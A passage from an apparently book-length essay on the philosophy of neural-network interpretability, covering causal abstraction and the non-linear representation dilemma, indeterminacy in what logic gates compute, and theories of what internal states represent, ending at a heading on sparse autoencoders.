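This network has a separate group of neurons for each variable, but trained networks rarely do. An earlier team that included Geiger and Icard trained a network on a similar task and found no suitable groups of neurons until they rotated the activation space. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two stages. We first recode the network's values with a reversible function, then group the recoded values into the algorithm's variables. A network implements an algorithm, relative to a class C of allowed recodings, if some recoding in C makes the equation true. The grouping matters too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

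### Changing one variable in a differently wired device

The choice of C determines whether two devices with different wiring can implement the same algorithm. The "comparing" and "copying" explanations of the four-input device, which Geiger and colleagues call M and M*, are an example. M compares each pair of inputs separately, in B1 and B2. M* compares only the first pair, in D1, and computes the final answer in D2 directly from all four inputs. If the inputs are A1 to A4, B2 is XNOR(A3, A4), which outputs 1 when A3 and A4 are equal.

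No single unit of M* holds B2, the result for the second pair, but we can recover it as B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). If the first pair matches, D1 is 1 and the final answer D2 equals B2. XNOR with 1 leaves D2 unchanged, so the formula gives B2. If the first pair does not match, D1 is 0 and D2 is the opposite of B2. XNOR with 0 reverses D2, which again gives B2.

Suppose a device is wired as M*, and we want to change B1 without changing B2. We must set D1 to the new value of B1, then change D2 so that the formula for B2 still gives XNOR(A3, A4).

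| Change in M | D1 in M* | D2 in M* |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | XOR(A3, A4), which is 1 if the second pair differs |

(Geiger and colleagues give the first of these recipes for setting B1 to 0, apparently by a slip.)

In M, we only have to hold one gate at a fixed value, but in M* we also have to rewire D2 so that it ignores the first pair and computes a different function of the second. Geiger and colleagues allow such replacements if they combine in the way that ordinary interventions do. For example, changing B1 and B2 must have the same result in either order. The replacements for M* meet this condition, so M* implements M if C includes the recoding. Many people would still hesitate to say that a child who solved the task by the steps of M* had used M.

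### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if C contains every reversible recoding of a layer's activations, and five assumptions hold, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that change several variables at once.

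1. The possible inputs can form a numbered list, even an endless one. This is true of all texts and of all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
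5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. They also tried 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in language models, where some words may be impossible to produce, but this seems rare in practice.

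The proof constructs an alignment map that works like a lookup table. For example, suppose a network computes XOR and has a layer of two neurons, with different activations for each of the four inputs. If we number the inputs from 1 to 4, in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), the map recodes the activations for input 1 as the pair (1, 1), those for input 2 as (2, 2), and so on. Either number in a pair identifies the input.

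An interchange intervention takes the first number from the source and keeps the second from the base. If the source is input 4 and the base is input 2, the result is (4, 2), a pair that no input produces. To continue the run, the researcher has to convert this pair back into activations. The network's normal operation doesn't constrain what (4, 2) should become, so the map's designer can choose activations that make the network give any answer.

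The table shows the answers required by three algorithms for XOR. The first algorithm stores the first input and later combines it with the second input, the second algorithm does the reverse, and the third computes the final answer immediately and stores it.

| Source | Base | Recoded pair | Stores first input | Stores second input | Stores final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
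| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the designer wants the network to implement the first algorithm, the map should convert (4, 2) into activations that lead to the answer 0. For the second algorithm, it should convert the same pair into activations that lead to 1. This way, each of the three algorithms can get an IIA of 100% on the same network, with no change to its weights. The map has to convert different pairs into different activations, but there are always enough. A small enough change to the activations leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many activations produce each answer. For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

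Everything that distinguishes one algorithm from another is in the map. The network only has to be capable of giving each answer and to be right when nobody intervenes. Without an intervention, a pair such as (2, 2) has to turn back into the original activations, so no map can correct a mistake the network makes on its own, which is why the theorem needs the fifth assumption.

### Learning the maps in practice

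A map that has been proved to exist may still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of three kinds. The simplest used single neurons as they are, the linear maps rotated (or reflected) the activation space, and the non-linear maps were small neural networks in which every step can be reversed. They scored the maps on examples that had not been used to train the maps.

One set of experiments used a version of the four-input task in which each input is a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that makes both comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network uses the results. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed that clue. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with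 random weights.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks to follow a known algorithm, which provided a control. The inputs formed three pairs, and the right answer was "true" if the second pair and at least one of the other two matched. An "AND-first" algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then combines the two results with OR. An "OR-first" algorithm checks whether the first or third pair matches, then uses AND to combine that result with whether the second pair matches. The table gives approximate scores for the layer in which the researchers had trained the network to store the intermediate results.

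| Algorithm the network was trained to follow | Type of map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-first | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| OR-first | Linear | 100% | 65% |
| Either | Non-linear | 100% | almost 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the non-linear maps could hardly tell the two algorithms apart.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They used the task in which Tom gives Ann a drink and the model has to supply "Ann". Their candidate algorithm stores whether the giver is the person named first in the sentence, then outputs the name that isn't the giver's. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes they tested. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with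 the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learn the task. This doesn't conflict with the theorem's fifth assumption, because that assumption concerns runs without an intervention and the IIA here counts only runs with one.

Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest of the four models (410 million parameters), their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did and came close to 100% only after full training. But IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

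None of the three kinds of map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first of the four inputs and does everything else in a single later step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, about chance on a yes-or-no task. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training had not found it. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached more than 99% on those examples, apparently by memorising them. With 1,280,000 examples, apparently too many to memorise, it stayed below 55% even on the examples it had trained on.

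The trained network also made this table unusually hard to learn. To follow the copying algorithm, a map has to distinguish two inputs with different first lists of numbers, even when the comparisons give the same results for both. In the network's third layer, the activations for such inputs still differed, but the closest were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs whose comparisons gave different results.

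Geiger and colleagues take these failures to show that the maps in the theorem are contrived and hard to find. That is true for the copying algorithm but does not fit the other results, where training easily produced maps of the same kind that aligned algorithms with untrained networks and with networks trained to do something else.

### Choosing which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about a network from causal abstraction unless we also make assumptions about how networks encode information. A philosophical response to the older arguments about rocks suggests a more precise diagnosis. Curtis-Trudel accepts for the sake of argument that every physical system implements every computation under some way of regarding the system. But once we fix one way of regarding the system, the claim that it implements a given computation can still be fully substantive.

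Likewise, once we fix the class of allowed maps, whether a network implements an algorithm is an empirical question. If we allow only rotations, the network trained to follow the OR-first algorithm implements it but, judging by the search, does not implement the AND-first algorithm. If we allow every reversible map, then by the theorem it implements both. These answers do not contradict each other, and the results of every possible intervention on the network are the same in either case. When two people accept all of those results and still disagree about whether the network "really" implements the AND-first algorithm, they are using different classes of maps. The choice between their answers is conceptually indeterminate until something determines which class to use.

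Linearity is the most popular candidate. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Smaller networks do have them. In one recurrent network that learned to repeat sequences, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position. If researchers search only with linear maps, they will miss any non-linearly encoded variables, and their failure will look like evidence for linearity.

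Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs ("the man is") and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). No competent language model follows this rule, but a linear map can make one appear to. The map needs only one direction along which the activations for masculine and feminine subjects differ, and another that makes plural verbs more or less likely. It joins the two into a single variable, so that swapping in the value from a feminine subject pushes the model towards a plural verb. This worked in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment in two dimensions.

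The 2026 paper proves that such a map exists whenever a model has both directions and the activations form compact groups that are far enough apart. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations. The construction resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the second direction need not be dormant and the model may use it constantly to make verbs agree with their subjects in number.

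The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because a researcher might expect to find it. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so it may do the same. If it does, replacing the carry in this sum with the 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers failed to find such a variable with rotations, but a rotation with the small linear adjustment produced one that passed the swap test much more often.

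Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map had identified. If the model relied on this plane to carry, many sums should have gone wrong, but accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13. The plane seems to matter slightly more than a random one, but far less than a carry should. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result alone is not conclusive. But manipulating the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would make no sense if the map had found the model's own way of carrying.

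Evidence other than the swap test therefore remains relevant after researchers choose a class of maps. If a model carries by using a certain plane, damaging that plane will disrupt carrying, and researchers can test this without deciding which maps to allow.

### Simple maps and natural parts

Another option is to prefer simpler maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. Training evidently made the algorithm easier to find, and the complexity of the map is a rough measure of how much easier.

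Researchers have no rule for how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a linear map gets 90% and a two-layer map gets 99%, nothing about the network determines whether the second layer is worth having. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, small models used to read information from a network's activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never make a vector longer, which would prevent a map from turning a tiny difference into a large effect. But allowing maps to double a vector's length isn't obviously illegitimate, so the exact limit is still a choice.

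Some philosophers would instead allow only maps that divide a system into its natural parts. Others would restrict the maps by what the system's internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that neither restriction follows from the theory of explanation behind causal abstraction. On that theory, we explain something by showing how to control it and what would have happened if things had been different. Even the strangest map in the theorem does this perfectly for the interventions it covers, so rejecting it requires a reason from outside that theory.

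### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and with it a notion of implementation so permissive that a network implements every algorithm for its task. They think a true statement about implementation can still be a bad explanation. We usually want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after further training, rather than explain a fixed list of responses, and we may have only a vague idea of what the task includes.

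Their example is a child who can tell whether the relation between two shapes (same or different) matches the relation between two faces. If the child does this using algorithm M, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to manage a new version of the task with arrows in place of faces. A child who failed would probably not have been using M in its general form. There is some evidence that language models allow similar predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variations of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

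Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test on the alignment maps themselves. Their main experiments with Pythia tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When they trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had probably memorised facts about particular names, much as the lookup table in the proof would.

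Testing generalisation can therefore expose some of the worst maps, but it does not always identify the right algorithm. In the networks trained to follow the AND-first or OR-first algorithm, the non-linear maps gave both algorithms almost perfect scores on inputs not used to train the maps. Like the training inputs, these inputs contained numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The map for the wrong algorithm might fail on larger numbers, but until someone tests this, the choice between the two algorithms remains empirically indeterminate.

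If we allow only the maps that best predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, we can compare any two maps by experiment, but we must first decide which new inputs count. The maps for the untrained Pythia model generalise to new sentences but not to new names. Experiments on the network can't settle which of these we should care about, because that depends on what we want the map for. An engineer who only wants to control a model's answers on a fixed set of prompts has no reason to reject a lookup table that works on all of them, but someone who has to predict its answers to strangers' prompts does.

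The reply by Geiger and colleagues therefore still leaves a conceptual question, but changes it from which maps are legitimate to what the explanation is for. This is progress, because people can often say what they want to predict or control even when they have no opinion about reversible functions. Once they have said it, much of what remains can be tested experimentally. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

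A purpose can give us a reason to choose between M and M*, although no intervention on a finished device could do so if we allow the recoding. Suppose a device is wired as M*, its units can learn, and its first pair of inputs will now be arrows instead of shapes. D1 and D2 will both have to learn to compare arrows, because both receive the first pair directly, whereas in a device wired as M only B1 would have to. Training acts on the actual connections, so a description that follows the wiring will predict more simply what the device has to learn and how it may go wrong while learning. For a device that will never learn again or meet a new kind of input, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could ask of an explanation than the control that either description provides.

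## What internal states stand for

Anyone who reads a network as a set of logic gates has to choose which internal values count as 1, and a simple electronic gate shows how much can depend on this choice. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

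| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means 1, and OR if low voltage means 1. The gate is the same in both cases, so an engineer could measure every voltage in it and still have no reason to call it an AND gate rather than an OR gate.

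Méloux and colleagues set this freedom aside by leaving relabelled gates out of their count of XOR readings. This is sensible for counting, since no experiment could distinguish readings that differ only in their labels, but it leaves open whether anything makes one set of labels correct.

The problem doesn't affect every function. NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so if we exchange the labels, we get NOT again. But only four of the 16 possible functions of two inputs stay the same, and each ignores one of its inputs. With five inputs the share falls to one in 65,536, so Fresco and colleagues reject the suggestion that the problem affects only tiny systems. Exchanging the labels throughout turns XOR into a test of whether the inputs are equal, so we can say that the XOR networks compute XOR only because their trainers had settled what counts as 0 and 1 at the inputs and the output.

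### Grouping states and labelling the groups

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir consider a device whose two inputs and output can each be low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle in every other case. To describe the device as a logic gate, we have to group the middle range with either the low or the high range, then decide which group stands for 1.

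| | Higher group means 1 | Lower group means 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle grouped with low | XOR | XNOR |
| Middle grouped with high | OR | AND |

Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the choice between the rows functional indeterminacy, because it concerns how physical states are grouped into computational states. They call the choice between the columns interpretative indeterminacy, because it concerns what those groups stand for. Swapping labels never turns XOR into OR, so moving from one row to the other requires regrouping the voltages.

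Interpretative indeterminacy also affects devices that work with ordinary numbers. Suppose a box receives 2 and 3 and outputs 5. It seems to add. But if each number stands for 2 raised to that number, the box has received 4 and 8 and output 32, so it multiplies. People multiplied with slide rules in much this way, by adding lengths marked on a logarithmic scale. Fresco and colleagues argue that accumulating voltage is different from adding numbers, so the fact that 2 volts and 3 volts make 5 volts doesn't show that the box really only adds.

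Some philosophers think the two kinds of indeterminacy are really one. Fresco and colleagues leave the question open, though their framework treats both choices as ways of attaching labels to the same measured voltages. The distinction is worth keeping for neural networks because experiments can help us choose a grouping even when they can't help us choose labels. For example, activation swaps favoured Ben's grouping over Ana's but didn't settle whether to call his gate NOR or OR. Grouping is not always testable, because if nothing is connected to the three-level device, or if the next component responds differently to each level, the device's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either row.

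### What could make it AND rather than OR

*The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines computation as indeterminate when a system could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which. If a logic gate could be computing either AND or OR, nothing inside it determines which, but its surroundings might, and philosophers disagree about which surroundings matter.

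In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends a semantic view, on which laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meanings, while stomachs and hurricanes have no meaningful states and compute nothing. Shagrir's shorter piece, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, applies this view to a gate that connects two pressure sensors to a robotic arm. The gate's output is high when at least one input is high. In the first arrangement, a touched sensor sends a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the second, a touched sensor sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are touched. It seems natural to explain the arm's movement by OR in the first case and AND in the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent, since pressure is represented by high voltage in the first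 arrangement and by low voltage in the second.

This argument targets Frances Egan's view that the physical states that carry a computation are real, but that what they represent is only a "gloss", a convenient way for us to describe them. In *Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two arrangements differ in their causes and effects. Once we know how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, we can explain everything the arm does, and facts about representation add nothing to the explanation.

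Egan is right that an engineer could predict all the arm's movements from a wiring diagram. But the diagram doesn't specify whether the system computes AND or OR, and Egan also thinks that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes. If we label an untouched sensor 1 and a motionless arm 1, the arrangement that seemed to compute OR computes AND, since the arm stays still only when both sensors are untouched. Shagrir points out that this indeterminacy can extend to the whole system, including the sensors and arm. If causes and effects don't determine which labels are correct, then on Egan's view the mathematical function also looks like a gloss.

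On mechanistic accounts, what a component computes depends on its job within a larger mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, thinks the computation depends on how a system interacts with its immediate environment. Fresco and colleagues illustrate the approach with a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. We can describe the part of the neuron where its signals merge as adding two quantities, or as multiplying two quantities by adding their logarithms. To choose between these descriptions, a biologist has to look beyond that part, for instance at neighbouring structures that show whether the incoming signals are logarithms.

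Other mechanists consider only the device itself and don't count the names "AND" and "OR" as part of its computation. Fresco and colleagues think Joe Dewhurst's version of this view has implausible results. Because it identifies a computation by specific physical properties such as voltages, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic AND gate would compute different functions, and some AND gates would compute the same function as some OR gates.

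Other philosophers hold perspectival views, on which what a system computes depends on the scientist's explanatory aims. Curtis-Trudel's view is similar, in that a system computes something only relative to a way of regarding it. On such views, one researcher can say that a system computes AND and another that it computes OR without contradicting each other. Fresco and colleagues don't think the indeterminacy needs to be resolved. They speculate that brains exploit it by using one group of neurons for different functions in different tasks.

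This disagreement is conceptual, because people can agree about every voltage, wire and movement of the arm and still disagree about what it takes to "compute AND". Once we adopt one of their answers, a particular case may depend on an empirical fact, such as which voltage a touched sensor sends. Shagrir's answer also leaves open what makes a voltage represent pressure. Researchers who study neural networks face the same problem whenever they name a feature.

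### Vehicles, contents and three conditions

A vehicle is something that represents, and its content is what it represents. The ink on a road sign is a vehicle, and the sharp bend ahead is its content. In a neural network, the vehicles are internal states. Researchers can measure these states exactly but have to infer their content.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) considers a language model that reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", the model answers that the doctor was unwell. The explanation might be that the model represents the doctor as male. To find out whether it does, we need to know what it would take for a pattern of activations to represent a person's gender.

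Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding defines a pattern as the activations of a part of the network across all the inputs of a task, since a single activation carries no information until we know how it compares with the others.

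Researchers can test whether a network's activations carry information about a property by training a probe to predict the property from them and checking whether it succeeds on new inputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) connects this practice with an old philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire.

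A successful probe shows little by itself about what an internal state represents. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked the model Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements, such as "This sentence is false", as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. A probe on one of the middle layers distinguished the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79%, where guessing would give 50%. This does not establish that the model represents impossibility. The model labelled 58 of the statements paradoxes, when only 32 were. The signal might reflect that a statement violates expectations, or the model might have learned in training to answer "paradox" to anything puzzling. Lee suggests changing the relevant activations to see whether the classifications change while unrelated behaviour stays the same.

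Harding's condition of use calls for an experiment of that kind, in which the researcher reduces the information about the property and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce what every plausible probe can recover, where "plausible" might mean that the probe is linear and no bigger than it needs to be. The test is also difficult because the same activations carry information about many things. To complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", a model might use both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. If an intervention damages the information about both, the researcher can't tell from a drop in accuracy which of them the model was using.

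The condition about misrepresentation is more controversial. Harding includes it because we often want to explain a network's mistakes. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation is that an internal state misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if internal states can be wrong about a word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. Unlike Harding, it also avoids defining representation relative to a task. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find the condition redundant for identifying beliefs. These objections concern whether a state represents anything. To determine what it represents, we still need to know which of its responses are mistakes.

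### A feature with two possible contents

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The network receives a game only as a list of moves. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that probes could still recover from its activations whether, for example, there was a black disc on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations to indicate a white disc there, the network made moves consistent with that change.

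Suppose a similar network learns only from positions in which it is Black's turn, and develops a feature that is active exactly when e4 holds a black disc. The feature might stand for "there is a black disc on e4" or for "the player to move has a disc on e4". Black is always the player to move in training, so both descriptions fit every training input and can differ only on White's turns.

| Whose turn | Disc on e4 | Active if it stands for "black disc" | Active if it stands for "disc of the player to move" |
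|---|---|---|---|
| Black (training) | black | yes | yes |
| Black (training) | white | no | no |
| White (new) | black | yes | no |
| White (new) | white | no | yes |

Anyone with the network can run the new positions, so the choice looks empirically indeterminate. Even if we run them and the feature follows the player to move, someone could still insist that it stands for a black disc and is wrong on White's turns, which the network never had to handle in training.

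This is a form of the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. If a state stood for whatever causes it, it could never misrepresent anything. A feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet raises the same problem. It responds mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate it too. It could stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misrepresent other bridges, or stand for a broader class of bridges and represent them correctly each time.

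In the Othello case, what the network does next can help us decide what the feature stands for. Suppose that on White's turns the network treats the discs that the feature picks out as its own, and plays well. We can explain this success if the feature stands for "disc of the player to move". If it stands for "black disc", the network plays well only because the feature is wrong about those discs every time. Harding's conditions favour the explanation that makes the state accurate when the network succeeds. We learn much less if the network plays badly on White's turns, because the feature might be inaccurate, or it might be accurate but the later layers never learned to use it on those turns.

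No experiment can distinguish between some other contents. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the feature could stand for "there is a black disc on e4" or for "the list of moves is one that puts a black disc on e4 under the rules of Othello". No input separates these, because every list that satisfies one description satisfies the other. Interventions don't help either. If we alter the activations and the network plays as though the disc were white, we can equally say that it plays as though it had been given a different list. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, like Quine's two translations of "gavagai".

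In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) discusses a more important version of this choice. Researchers have found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in language models, even though the models learned only from text. This resemblance doesn't show that the models represent colours. Such resemblances are easy to find, so it might be a coincidence, or the activations might mirror patterns in the text that in turn mirror the colours. Williams argues that a resemblance can give a state content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task.

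With colours, unlike in Othello, the text and the world don't match exactly. Two colours can look alike even though people write about them in different contexts. Researchers could look for such pairs and check whether the model's activations correspond to how the colours look or to the contexts, and which of the two its correct answers depend on. The results would be evidence about which resemblance the model uses. But a sufficiently elaborate description of the text might also fit all the results, since everything the model learned about colours came from text.

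### Facts outside the network

On some theories of content, a network's history or surroundings determine what its internal states stand for. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her all the weights and every step of the calculation, but credit appears nowhere in them. The bank then explains that the developers collected millions of old cases in which people had assigned credit scores, then adjusted the weights until the network's scores came close to those. With different data, the same initial network could have ended up assessing people's politics.

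Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends on facts outside the system, including its causal history. Suppose that two companies happened to arrive at exactly the same weights, one by training on credit scores and the other by training on ratings of political affiliation. Both networks would output 550 for Lucie. On an externalist view that relies on training history, the number would be about credit in one network and politics in the other. Researchers could not detect this difference by probing or intervening on the networks, but they could find it in the companies' records. There would therefore be a fact about what the number means, and the choice between the two contents would be empirically indeterminate, provided that evidence about a network's origin counts as evidence about the network.

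Theories based on function are a common form of this view. They identify a state's content with what the state has the function of indicating, rather than with everything that causes it. If training preserved a feature because it helped the model respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature is in error when another bridge activates it. This gives a principled answer to the disjunction problem, but only where the history distinguishes the candidate contents. In the imagined Othello network, "black disc" and "disc of the player to move" coincided in every training position, so representing either would have helped equally. Even a complete record of the training would therefore not determine which of the two the network represents.

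Function-based theories also have trouble with systems that have the right structure but not the right history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact duplicate of a person. This duplicate, Swampman, would speak and act like the original, but its states would have no evolutionary or personal history to give them functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies Nicholas Shea's theory to machine learning. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. They could acquire it as Swampman interacted with the world, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. It is less clear what follows for a network whose weights were set at random and never changed.

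A system's language community may matter too. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. They think the octopus still would not understand the word "coconut", because it has no way to connect the word with coconuts. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words can refer to things because the tasks it performs make it a member of the right kind of linguistic community. Most people who talk about distant stars have no direct contact with them either. Both sides could accept the same complete description of a model's weights and training text and still disagree about which connections to the world are enough for reference.

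In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth has a different substance, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water. Putnam persuaded many philosophers that "water" means H₂O when we say it and XYZ when our twins do, which suggests that content may depend on surroundings. Two identical language models trained on identical text, one on each planet, would presumably differ in the same way. Chalmers thinks that mental states have this "wide" content as well as a "narrow" content that depends only on what is inside the system. He suggests that for most purposes in interpretability, a researcher without access to the surroundings can say "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and lose little. So two researchers who disagree about what a feature stands for might each be right about a different kind of content, and finding out which kind each means could end the disagreement without an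 experiment.

### Interpreting a whole system

Another tradition starts with the whole system instead of the history of single states. In the 1970s Davidson asked how someone could work out another person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, a programme he called "radical interpretation". He allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers suggests a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus the relevant facts about its environment.

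Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has a belief roughly when the best interpretation of the system includes that belief. On this view, if two interpretations do equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. An externalist who can't decide between two contents has a reason to search for old training records, but an interpretationist has a reason only if the records would make one interpretation better. Dennett similarly thought that one complicated object could be many different computing machines at once. A brain, unlike an engineered machine, has no designer who can say which changes count as input and which as noise.

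Chalmers divides theories of content into those based on information and those based on use, and places interpretationism in the second group. Information-based theories seem to work well for perception, as when a neuron represents an edge because edges make it fire. They work less well for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Use-based theories do better there, but Chalmers says they "often leave many indeterminacies". Philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches. Doing so would rule out many bad descriptions of the Othello feature, including any that fit the inputs but cannot explain the later moves. It would not determine whether the feature represents the board or the list of moves, because both descriptions fit equally well on information and on use.

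Chalmers mainly proposes that researchers aim for propositional interpretability, which means finding out a system's attitudes to whole propositions and not only which concepts are active in it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, it matters whether they form "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too. For example, a bank would want to know whether its system believes that lenders often refuse people from a certain group or has that outcome as a goal. Chalmers imagines a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities.

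Each entry in such a log would have to specify what an internal state stands for, so the earlier difficulties return. Kevin Meng and colleagues found the part of a language model that seemed most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed a belief about the tower rather than an association between words. Yet the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". Testing more prompts would show how far the change extends, and might reveal that the model uses separate mechanisms to get from tower to city and from city to tower.

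There might be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes that the tower is in Rome. Chalmers compares models whose answers depend on the wording with people in what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" states of believing. A man may sincerely say that his children are equally clever but regularly act as if one were less clever. We could know everything he says and does and still hesitate to say that he believes they are equally clever. Chalmers also expects "belief" to have several meanings, so disputes about which is real belief will be at least partly verbal, and he is willing to replace the word with more precise terms designed for AI. Following that approach, a thought log could record that the model puts the tower in Rome when asked where it is or how to visit it, but not when asked to name a tower in Rome.

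## How many features a network has

Researchers have to identify a feature before they can ask what it stands for. Many lists of features in language models, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, come from a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Two runs on the same network can produce quite different lists. Either the differences are errors that better training would correct, or a network has no single list of features to find.

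### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

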